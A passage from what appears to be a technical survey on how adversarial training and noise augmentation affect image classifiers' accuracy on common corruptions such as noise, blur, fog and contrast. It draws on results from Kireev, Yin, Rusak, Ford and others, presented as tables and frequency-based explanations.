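| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| **Mean** | **0.85** | **0.85** |

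The means are equal, but adversarial training changed robustness to individual perturbations. It raised the noise and blur scores by about 0.15 and lowered the contrast score by 0.12. The two kinds of robustness are related here, positively for some perturbations and negatively for others, and the effects happen to cancel when averaged over this list.

The answer depends on which changes the test includes. If it had kept three noises and four blurs, as ImageNet-C does, and each had scored like the one noise or one blur that Laugros and colleagues kept, the mean would be 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.88 for the other. Neither weighting is correct in general, because the right weights depend on how often each change occurs where the classifier will be used.

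A second problem is that the ratio score can stay the same even when accuracy on perturbed images falls. Like relative mCE, it gives a perfect score to a classifier that labels every image the same. Laugros and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the ordinary network, at 83%. If adversarial training had lowered this to, say, 75%, a mean score of 0.85 would correspond to 64% accuracy on perturbed images, compared with 71% for the ordinary network with the same score. The study also had no network trained only at small radii, so its results don't rule out a gain there.

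Their evidence is stronger on the reverse question, whether training on common perturbations protects against adversarial attacks. A network trained on all ten perturbations reached a mean score of 0.97 on them. Against PGD with full access to the network, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network. Scores this close to zero could hide a small benefit at smaller radii. But on FGSM examples computed on a different network, where there was plenty of room for improvement, the trained network scored 0.67 and the ordinary network 0.68. Training on a broad mix of ordinary image changes therefore gave no visible protection against attacks of this size.

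### What happens when the radius is smaller

Kireev and colleagues treated the radius as a setting to tune. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii, up to 16/255, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation radius of 1/255 raised the network's accuracy on corrupted images by about eight points and lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than two, from 95.1% to 93.3%. Training at the radius used in most earlier work did not improve accuracy on corrupted images.

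Training at small radii also takes little compute. One FGSM step per image was enough, and training took 1.3 hours on one graphics card instead of 0.8. At 8/255, Kireev and colleagues switched to ten steps of PGD, because one-step training at large radii can produce a network that resists FGSM but not stronger attacks.

The pattern is the same for ℓ2 perturbations, for which they also give the accuracy on each corruption.

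| ℓ2 training radius | 0 (ordinary) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
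| Fog | 88.5% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| **All 15 corruptions** | **74.6%** | **81.9%** | **83.4%** | **82.9%** | **79.4%** | **73.7%** |

The best average comes at a radius of 0.1, a fifth of the standard 0.5. This agrees fairly well with the ℓ∞ result, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.22. The best radius depends on the corruption. It is about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while results on fog and contrast get worse even at 0.01, the smallest radius in the study.

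Kireev and colleagues chose these radii using accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, which could have inflated the results. When they chose again using only the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning, they got the same radii on CIFAR-10.

### Why the gain rises and then falls

Training within a ball of radius 0.1 helps, which may seem odd because most corruptions are well over ten times that long. Kireev and colleagues found that the average ℓ2 length of a CIFAR-10-C corruption ranges from 0.4 for the mildest defocus blur to 13 for the strongest brightness change. In 69 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the average exceeds 1.74, the greatest ℓ2 length an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can have.

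The half-space formula suggests an explanation for noise. A linear classifier whose nearest error is 0.1 away misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.043, and noise of that strength has a typical length of about 2.4 on CIFAR-10. Moving the boundary slightly farther away therefore lets the classifier tolerate much larger random changes. Kireev and colleagues suggest that something similar happens for other corruptions, but acknowledge that their setting is more complex and includes many kinds of change that the theory does not cover.

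They also tested a simpler explanation, that adversarial training helps only by making the network's output change more slowly around each image. At very small radii, adversarial training is almost equivalent to penalising the size of the loss gradient, which has this smoothing effect. If smoothing fully explained the benefit, the penalty alone should work as well, but at its best strength it reached only 78% to 79% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

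The later fall comes from a loss of clean accuracy. An ordinary network uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including faint ones that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. A larger training radius makes more of these patterns unreliable, so the network has to rely on the rest. It then misclassifies more clean images, and it still misclassifies most of them when they are blurred or noisy.

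The columns for the larger radii show this. At a radius of 1, accuracy under Gaussian noise is 78.4%, almost as high as the 79.0% under brightness changes, the easiest corruption for the ordinary network. But the adversarially trained network makes three times as many mistakes on brightened images as the ordinary one. The network trained at a radius of 0.1 gains most of the resistance to noise and loses little accuracy on easy images.

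Kireev and colleagues also tried to balance the two aims by mixing clean images into the training batches. Tuning the mixture gave about the same accuracy as tuning the radius, so they kept tuning the radius, which is simpler.

The training radius alone does not determine how adversarial training affects accuracy on common corruptions. At a radius of 8/255, the public network that Ford and colleagues tested gained more than four points, while the network that Kireev and colleagues trained lost almost one. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. This is plausible, since a larger network may keep more clean accuracy at the same radius, but they did not isolate the cause. At the best small radius, results for the larger architecture were similar to those for the small one. The larger architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from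 75.6% to 84.8% with ℓ∞ training and to 85.5% with ℓ2 training.

Adversarial training can improve calibration as well as accuracy on corrupted images. A classifier attaches a probability to each answer, and its calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from the share of answers that are correct. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 reduced this error from 16.6% to 10.8%. Larger radii reduced it further even as accuracy fell. Lower calibration error alone does not make a classifier better, because one that gave every class the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless. On clean images, calibration became slightly worse.

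### The gain nearly disappears on ImageNet

Kireev and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. They tried ℓ∞ radii from 0.01/255 to 4/255 and ℓ2 radii from 0.02 to 0.2.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, best radius | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| ℓ2 adversarial, best radius | 86.3% | 48.4% |

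The best gain is 0.9 points, compared with 8.8 on CIFAR-10-C. The ℓ∞ gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance, since the corruption accuracy of a related method had a standard deviation of 0.2 points when Kireev and colleagues trained it three times on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 gain appeared only on badly damaged images. The ℓ2-trained network was 0.8 points worse than the ordinary one at the lowest severity and 2.5 points better at the highest.

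Choosing a suitable radius therefore seems to avoid the ten-point losses that Rusak and colleagues measured, although the two studies used different networks and numbers of classes. It does not produce a substantial gain. Clean accuracy barely changed in these experiments, so the best radii may have been small enough to leave the network almost unchanged. The benefit also did not extend to other difficult images. With ℓ2 training, accuracy stayed at 33.2% on artistic renditions of the same objects and fell from 5.9% to 5.5% on a set of deliberately hard photographs. Kireev and colleagues got larger gains on ImageNet-100-C by combining a modified form of adversarial training with data augmentation.

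### How well the small-radius networks resist attacks

Kireev and colleagues attacked their ℓ2-trained network with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, Auto-PGD, at ℓ2 radii from 0.05 to 0.5. They plot the results without giving numbers, and describe the network as substantially more robust than an ordinary one. They do not report robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

A network trained at 1/255 would probably score low against attacks at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues note that resistance to attacks, unlike resistance to corruptions, does not extend far beyond the radius used in training. An attacker limited to 8/255 can change every pixel value by eight times the training limit.

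Rusak and colleagues found the opposite combination. When they attacked their adversarially trained ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, its accuracy fell only from 60.5% to 58.5%, while the ordinary network's fell from 75.2% to 18.1%. Yet the adversarially trained network was the one that lost ten points on ImageNet-C. Choosing the network that best resists attacks can therefore mean choosing one that does worse on corrupted images.

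### When mean accuracy and mCE give opposite answers

Whether adversarial training helps on common corruptions can depend on the metric, even for the same network and images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training raised mean accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better, from 100 to 108.

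Yin and colleagues used the ordinary network instead of AlexNet as the baseline for mCE, so the ordinary network scores 100 on every corruption.

| Corruption | Error, ordinary | Error, adversarial | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 43% | 20% | 47 |
| Shot noise | 32% | 17% | 53 |
| Pixelation | 27% | 15% | 56 |
| Impulse noise | 46% | 31% | 67 |
| Contrast | 18% | 23% | 128 |
| Brightness | 5% | 13% | 260 |
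| Fog | 10% | 27% | 270 |
| **All 15 corruptions** | **23%** | **19%** | **108** |

The ordinary network made few mistakes on fog and brightness, so a moderate rise in error multiplied the error rate by about 2.7 on fog and 2.6 on brightness. The mean score over the other thirteen corruptions is 84, a clear improvement. One additional percentage point of error on brightness raises its score by 20, while one on impulse noise raises its score by about 2. The 23-point improvement on glass blur therefore counts for less in the mean than the 8-point loss on brightness.

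The adversarially trained network's accuracies match those Ford and colleagues had published, apart from rounding. Their own accuracy gain, from 76.3% to 80.9%, also becomes a loss when measured by mCE. The adversarially trained network has an mCE of about 114 relative to their ordinary network.

A smaller radius removes the contradiction. Calculating mCE from the ℓ2 results of Kireev and colleagues, again with the ordinary network as the baseline, gives about 80 for the network trained at a radius of 0.1. That network is better than the ordinary one by both measures. At the standard radius of 0.5, mean accuracy is still almost five points above the ordinary network's, but mCE is about 110. Errors on fog more than triple at this radius, and those on brightness and contrast more than double.

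The two scores are much less likely to conflict on ImageNet-C, where AlexNet is the usual baseline. AlexNet's error rate is high on every corruption, ranging from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise in the tables of Rusak and colleagues. The weight of a percentage point therefore varies by a factor of only 1.6 between corruptions, compared with about nine in the table above. Adversarial training made their ResNet-50 worse on both scores, lowering accuracy by ten points and raising mCE from about 77 to 89.

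Mean accuracy, ideally weighted by how often each corruption occurs, is the better metric for estimating how many mistakes a classifier will make. An mCE measured against a good ordinary network is more useful for detecting whether a defence has damaged performance that was already good. For a camera that often operates in fog, the adversarially trained network would perform worse despite its higher mean accuracy.

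## Why can accuracy improve on noise and blur but fall on fog and contrast?

Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both make a CIFAR-10 network better on noisy images and worse on foggy ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* offers an explanation. Noise and most blurs mainly affect an image's fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly affect its broad patterns of light and dark. Training on noise or on attacks teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so it depends more on the broad patterns. This explains much of what happens on noise, blur and fog, but an experiment in the same paper shows that the explanation is incomplete.

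### Spatial frequency

A plot of brightness along one row of pixels in a landscape photograph may rise slowly from a dark hillside to a bright sky, with small, rapid wiggles where there are leaves. Any such curve is a sum of waves, and the spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the image. A whole image is a sum of two-dimensional waves, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave.

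A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide. Its lowest frequency, zero, is a uniform grey that sets the average brightness. A wave with one cycle across the image makes one half lighter and the other half darker. At the highest frequency, 16 cycles, every other pixel is light. Low frequencies therefore carry shading and large shapes, and high frequencies carry texture, sharp edges and grain.

These waves are perpendicular directions in the space of images, so the squared ℓ2 length of any change to an image is the sum of the squared strengths of its waves. A wave's squared strength is called its energy. Because these energies add up to a total, we can calculate what share of a corruption's energy is at high frequencies. Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues call a corruption "high-frequency" only relative to natural images.

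### How a Fourier heat map is made

A Fourier heat map shows a classifier's error rate at each frequency separately. Yin and colleagues make one as follows.

1. Choose a frequency (i, j) and construct the wave Uᵢⱼ with that frequency and an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Add the wave to each test image x, using a fixed length v and a random sign r, which is +1 or −1. The perturbed image is x + r·v·Uᵢⱼ. In a colour image, perturb each colour channel independently.
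3. Measure the error rate on the perturbed images and plot it as a colour at point (i, j), with the lowest frequency in the centre of the map.
4. Repeat for every frequency.

They used v = 4 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and v = 15.7 on the whole ImageNet validation set. These lengths are much larger than the usual ℓ2 attack radii, but the waves do not depend on the classifier.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at low frequencies. Gaussian augmentation had the same effect on ImageNet.

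Yin and colleagues then tested whole bands of frequencies, using random noise with an ℓ2 length of 8. When the noise contained only a 3 × 3 block of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either other network. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did much worse than the other two.

### Where each corruption's energy lies

Yin and colleagues measured the spectrum of a corruption by subtracting each clean image from its corrupted copy and averaging the strength of each frequency in the difference. Gaussian noise has about the same energy at every frequency, so it has far more high-frequency energy than a natural image. Many blurs remove or alter fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast have most of their energy at low frequencies.

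They also reduced each spectrum to one number:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

The filter H keeps a 27 × 27 block of the 32 × 32 frequencies, centred on the highest. Noise spread evenly across all frequencies would have 27²/32², or 71%, of its energy in that block. Across the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training tended to improve accuracy where this share was high and reduce it where the share was low.

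Contrast is an unusual member of the low-frequency group because lowering it weakens every wave in the same proportion, including those that carry fine detail. Lowering the contrast multiplies every pixel's difference from the average brightness by a factor c below 1. The change is then −(1 − c) × (x − average), a scaled copy of the image itself, so most of its energy also lies at low frequencies.

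### Why noise and attacks favour broad patterns

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the strength of every wave. If a broad wave in a picture has a strength of 5 and a fine wave has a strength of 0.05, the noise typically changes the broad wave by about 2% and the fine one by about 200%. Fine patterns may help tell cats from dogs in clean images, but a network trained on noisy copies cannot rely on them.

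Adversarial training also makes weak, fine patterns unreliable, because an attacker can erase many of them at once. Erasing the fine wave takes a perturbation of length 0.05. Squared lengths add, and 100 × 0.05² = 0.5², so an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can erase a hundred such waves together. The same attacker can remove at most a tenth of the broad wave.

Ordinary networks use these patterns. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images from which they had removed most frequencies. One network reached more than 50% accuracy using high-frequency detail that people can barely see. Another exceeded 30% on images that looked like simple blobs of colour.

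### The losses on fog and contrast

If relying on low frequencies causes the losses, a network that a filter forces to rely on them should show similar losses, even without noise or attacks in training. Yin and colleagues tested this with two more CIFAR-10 networks, each with a filter in front. The low-pass filter removed high frequencies from every image, and the high-pass filter removed only the very lowest frequencies.

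| Accuracy | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 54% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 47% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 86% | 72% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 88% |
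| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 78% |

The low-pass filter reproduced the pattern, with large accuracy gains on glass blur and pixelation and losses on fog and contrast. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy by 14 points on shot noise but only 2 on fog.

The ImageNet results support the account more strongly. There the high-pass filter *raised* accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%, while clean accuracy fell by only about one point. A low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog to 40%. (The main text of the paper describes the high-pass filter as harmful on every corruption, which is true only of the CIFAR-10 results.)

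Motion blur fits this explanation less well. It removes fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail should handle it better, as the network with the low-pass filter did. But Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy on motion blur by four points, and adversarial training left it almost unchanged. The gains on blur came mainly from glass blur and Gaussian blur.

In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the accuracy losses on fog and contrast grow with severity, and they grow more with Gaussian augmentation than with adversarial training.

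| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian augmentation, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Contrast, strongest | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |
| Fog, mildest | 94.9% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Fog, strongest | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |

The average accuracy loss on contrast from adversarial training is less certain than the loss on fog. Ford and colleagues measured a loss of 15 points, but Yin and colleagues measured only 5, and their ordinary network did worse on contrast than Ford and colleagues' did. Both papers show a large loss on contrast from Gaussian augmentation.

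JPEG compression can also hide these losses. Ford and colleagues compared two Inception v3 networks, one trained with Gaussian noise, on ImageNet images with the strongest fog. When they applied the fog directly to the images, training with noise lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the public benchmark's compressed files, it lowered accuracy only from 42.9% to 40.3%. The gap shrank because compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 8 points but barely changed the noise-trained network's.

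### Training on noise that resembles fog

If the frequencies in the training perturbations determined the result, training on low-frequency noise should improve accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding "fog noise" to the training images. This noise consists of random waves with the same typical strength at each frequency as the fog corruption.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
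|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy fell at all five severities, and by 28 points at the highest. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, nearly as large a loss as Gaussian augmentation caused. Yet the network's heat map showed more robustness to low-frequency waves than before. Each heat map result covers only one wave, so good results do not guarantee robustness to a corruption made of many waves.

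Fog noise matches the typical strength of each wave in fog, but its waves are independent of one another. In an image of real fog, the waves combine into a cloud that lightens the picture and washes out what lies behind it. A network could therefore learn to tolerate the random light and dark patches in fog noise without learning to recognise an object through haze.

Yin and colleagues suggest another reason. Most of a natural image is at low frequencies, so a network can ignore high frequencies and still classify well, but it has much more trouble ignoring low ones. As they filtered ImageNet images more heavily, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones. On this view, noise at low frequencies damages information for which the network has no good substitute.

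The experiment does not undermine the evidence from the filters, which shows that a network's accuracy depends on which frequencies it uses. It does show that one cannot choose training noise simply by matching the spectrum of the corruption one expects. (Several later training methods use the frequency spectrum in other ways.)

### Attacks also use low frequencies

A popular explanation of adversarial examples was that attacks mainly change the high-frequency components of an image. This idea motivated several of the failed defences, including JPEG compression.

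Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one, and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that caused errors. The perturbations for the ordinary network had roughly equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of their energy was at high frequencies than in natural images. The perturbations for the adversarially trained network had most of their energy at low frequencies, much as natural images do.

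This fits the idea that adversarial training makes fine detail less useful to both the network and its attacker. But removing high frequencies is not a defence. The frequencies an attack uses depend on the algorithm that finds it, and an attacker who expects a filter can search for errors at the frequencies that remain. The heat map suggests that this search would be easy against an ordinary network, which has many errors even at fairly low frequencies.

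An attacker may not need PGD. Adding a single wave to an image requires no access to the network's gradients. Waves with an ℓ2 length of 15.7 could reduce ImageNet accuracy to below 30%, and some of length 24 reduced it to below 10%. People could still recognise the objects, but the waves are visible, and their ℓ2 length is five to eight times the usual radius of 3.

Heat maps from a few networks may not apply to others. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) measures sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the image, which works for any differentiable model. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo find that a network's training data, architecture and training method all affect which frequencies it is most sensitive to.

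### Adversarial training and spurious features

The features a classifier relies on can be described as spurious or core, as well as by their frequency. A spurious feature tends to accompany the label in the training data but does not determine it. Water is a spurious feature for ducks, because most photographs of ducks contain it but a duck can also stand on grass. A core feature, such as the shape of the beak, belongs to the object itself.

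Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They analyse a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features, all normally distributed. For an attacker with an ℓp radius of ε, the expected worst-case squared error is

L = σ² + 2c₁ε‖θ‖_q σ + ε²‖θ‖_q²

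where θ contains the model's weights, σ² is its mean squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, so the model can limit the damage by choosing weights with a small ℓq norm.

A case with two features shows what follows. Let the core feature x_c have a standard deviation of 1, and let the model predict y = x_c + w, where w is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spurious feature is x_s = x_c + n, a less accurate copy of the core feature, where n has a standard deviation of 0.2. One model predicts x_c. Another predicts the average of x_c and x_s. With ε = 0.5, their expected squared errors are:

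| Situation | Core feature only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ℓ1 attack | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ℓ∞ attack, spurious feature on a scale three times as large | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| No attack, x_s no longer related to x_c | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Without an attack, the spurious feature only adds error. An ℓ2 attacker can shift the core-only prediction by 0.5 but the average by only 0.35, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Training against this attack therefore favours the average. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by the full 0.5, so averaging doesn't reduce the shift. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, however, it can contribute the same amount to the prediction with a third of the weight, and the ℓ∞ attacker can shift the average by only 0.33.

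In the last row, the spurious feature keeps the same spread but loses its connection with the core feature. This raises the averaging model's error from 0.02 to 0.52 but does not change the core-only model's error.

Moayeri and colleagues found similar effects in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two norms and five radii per norm. One test replaced each object's background with one from another image of the same class or with a random one. Accuracy was lower with random backgrounds, and this gap was larger than for an ordinary network in nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. For a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

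Blur and noise preserve the connection between background and label, since a blurred photograph of a duck still has water in it. A change of setting can break that connection. Moayeri and colleagues tested both kinds of change. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their clean accuracy than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet-C, all the networks kept roughly the same fraction of their clean accuracy. But that test covered only the noise, blur and digital corruptions, so it provides no evidence about fog, and its average could hide a loss on contrast.

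The theory is also limited because it treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, although in a photograph they may overlap, as when colour is a clue to the class. It describes the training objective with unlimited data and does not cover how a neural network learns from a finite set of images.

Training on adversarially perturbed data does not always increase a classifier's reliance on spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study linear classifiers on data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that usually does. They train one classifier on clean data, perturb the data to fool it, train a second classifier on the perturbed data, and test both on data where the spurious feature is uninformative.

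With small ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier did better than the first when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it did better if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one, and worse if the reverse was true. Perturbing the data anew at each training step, as real adversarial training does, gave similar results. These experiments all used synthetic data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. The results show that the harm occurs only under some conditions, but we can't use them to predict which image classifiers it will affect.

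### When robustness to two attacks is impossible

Some trade-offs between types of perturbation are unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than chance on average against both. They prove that such pairs exist for a simple artificial problem.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With α = 2 and 10,000 weak features, η is only 0.02, but the sign of their sum matches y 97.7% of the time.

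An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, but has almost no effect on x₀. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes across all features can total at most 2, can flip x₀ but can barely affect the weak features as a group.

When the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak features of an example with label +1, those features have mean −η, while x₀ is still +1 with probability p₀. When the ℓ1 attacker flips x₀ in an example with label −1, the weak features also have mean −η and x₀ is also +1 with probability p₀. The two perturbed examples follow the same distribution but have opposite labels, so a classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. The same holds with the labels reversed. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, no better than always answering +1.

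Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image. They place the features on a grid and let the attacker move x₀ to any of N positions. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. A classifier can resist the movement by ignoring x₀, but then it must rely on weak features that the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

Both proofs depend on this artificial distribution, in which the attacks cancel the two available sources of information. Tramèr and Boneh say that real data are much more complex. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained against two types of attack could still resist both, though their error rate on each was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of networks trained against that type alone. The theorems also concern worst-case attacks and do not apply to a random sample of noise or fog.

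### Which account fits which loss

Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean images, and some of the losses on corrupted images seem to be part of that general drop. In tests by Yin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by nine points on clean images and by eight on brightened ones. In tests by Ford and colleagues, the losses on the mildest fog and contrast changes were also about eight points each. The loss of 32 points on the strongest fog is much too large to explain this way.

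Gaussian augmentation is the clearest evidence for the frequency account. It lowered clean accuracy by less than three points, but lowered accuracy on fog by 18 points and on contrast by 25. Given these results and the filter experiments, the best available explanation of the fog loss is that the augmented model relies more on low frequencies, even though the fog-noise experiment shows that matching spectra cannot repair the loss.

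For contrast, the size of the remaining signal may matter as much as its frequency. If an object differs from its background by 160/255, reducing the contrast to a tenth leaves a difference of 16/255. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 8/255 could erase that difference by moving the object and background towards each other. A network trained to ignore changes of this size might also ignore much of the remaining picture. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why low contrast is so damaging even though it weakens all frequencies equally.

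Spurious features better explain the accuracy losses on new backgrounds and settings, where the frequency account makes no clear prediction. Fog does hide backgrounds, but none of these experiments links this to the loss of accuracy on fog. The theorem on spatial attacks may be relevant to the losses that Laugros and colleagues observed on rotation and translation, though they applied these changes at random.

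The theory allows a network to gain accuracy on noise without losing it on fog. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations selected by an automated search for clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those. Accuracy was still higher than the ordinary network's on shot noise (78% versus 68%), fog (95% versus 90%) and contrast (95% versus 82%). It was lower only on pixelation (71% versus 73%), although the heat maps showed the network had become less robust at some frequencies.

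## Can training on random or learned noise serve both aims?

Adding random noise to the training images is the simplest way to prepare a classifier for corrupted ones. Because it requires no attack, a training step takes about as much compute as an ordinary one. Before 2020, the method seemed to help little except on noisy images. Rusak and colleagues then found settings that raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten points, with gains on blurred and compressed images too. Training on noise also makes a network slightly harder to attack, but the measured gains on ImageNet are at perturbation radii far below the standard ones. More elaborate methods learn the noise or give extra weight to its worst samples, but they still fall far short of adversarial training under attack.

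### Why the early results were mixed

Several groups had already trained networks on noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on a fixed set of corruptions in 2018 and found no benefit on other corruptions, but Rusak and colleagues point out that the noise in that study was far stronger. Another group added Gaussian noise only to small patches of each image, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.6%. Ford and colleagues added noise to whole images and raised Inception v3's accuracy from 38.8% to 42.7%.

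Ford and colleagues trained from scratch and added noise to every image, with σ drawn at random between zero and a maximum. Rusak and colleagues instead fine-tuned a network already trained on clean images. They tuned σ, trying nine values, and added noise to only half of each batch to protect clean accuracy.

ResNet-50 did best with noise of about σ = 0.5, which is half the full range of pixel values and stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.38). Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 49.4%, and clean accuracy barely changed (75.9%, compared with 76.1%). Drawing σ from the five levels used in ImageNet-C gave almost the same overall accuracy, 49.2%, but improved accuracy less on corruptions other than noise.

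With the new settings, Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 8.6 points, more than twice the gain Ford and colleagues had measured, and its clean accuracy rose slightly instead of falling. This comparison does not show which of the three changes mattered most. Rusak and colleagues also tried training ResNet-50 from scratch on noise, which worked less well than fine-tuning.

One objection is that this training breaks the benchmark's rules, because Gaussian noise is among the 15 test corruptions. Training on one kind of noise also helps on the others, so a fair comparison leaves out all three noises. On the other 12 corruptions, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The fog and contrast losses from the CIFAR-10 experiments almost disappeared, with accuracy falling from 46% to 44% on fog and staying at 39% on contrast. Training on speckle noise, which the rules allow, gave 46.4% on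 all 15 corruptions.

### Overfitting to one noise level

To study the effect of the clean half of the batch, Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise on every image or on half of them, and tuned σ separately for each. The best σ was 0.05 with noise on every image and 0.1 with noise on half.

| Accuracy | Ordinary | Noise on every image | Noise on half | ℓ2 adversarial, ε = 0.1 |
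|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.4% | 76.8% | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 72.0% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| Zoom blur | 79.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 58.4% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| **All 15 corruptions** | **74.6%** | **80.5%** | **85.0%** | **83.4%** |
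| **Without the three noises** | **80.1%** | **79.4%** | **83.9%** | **83.8%** |

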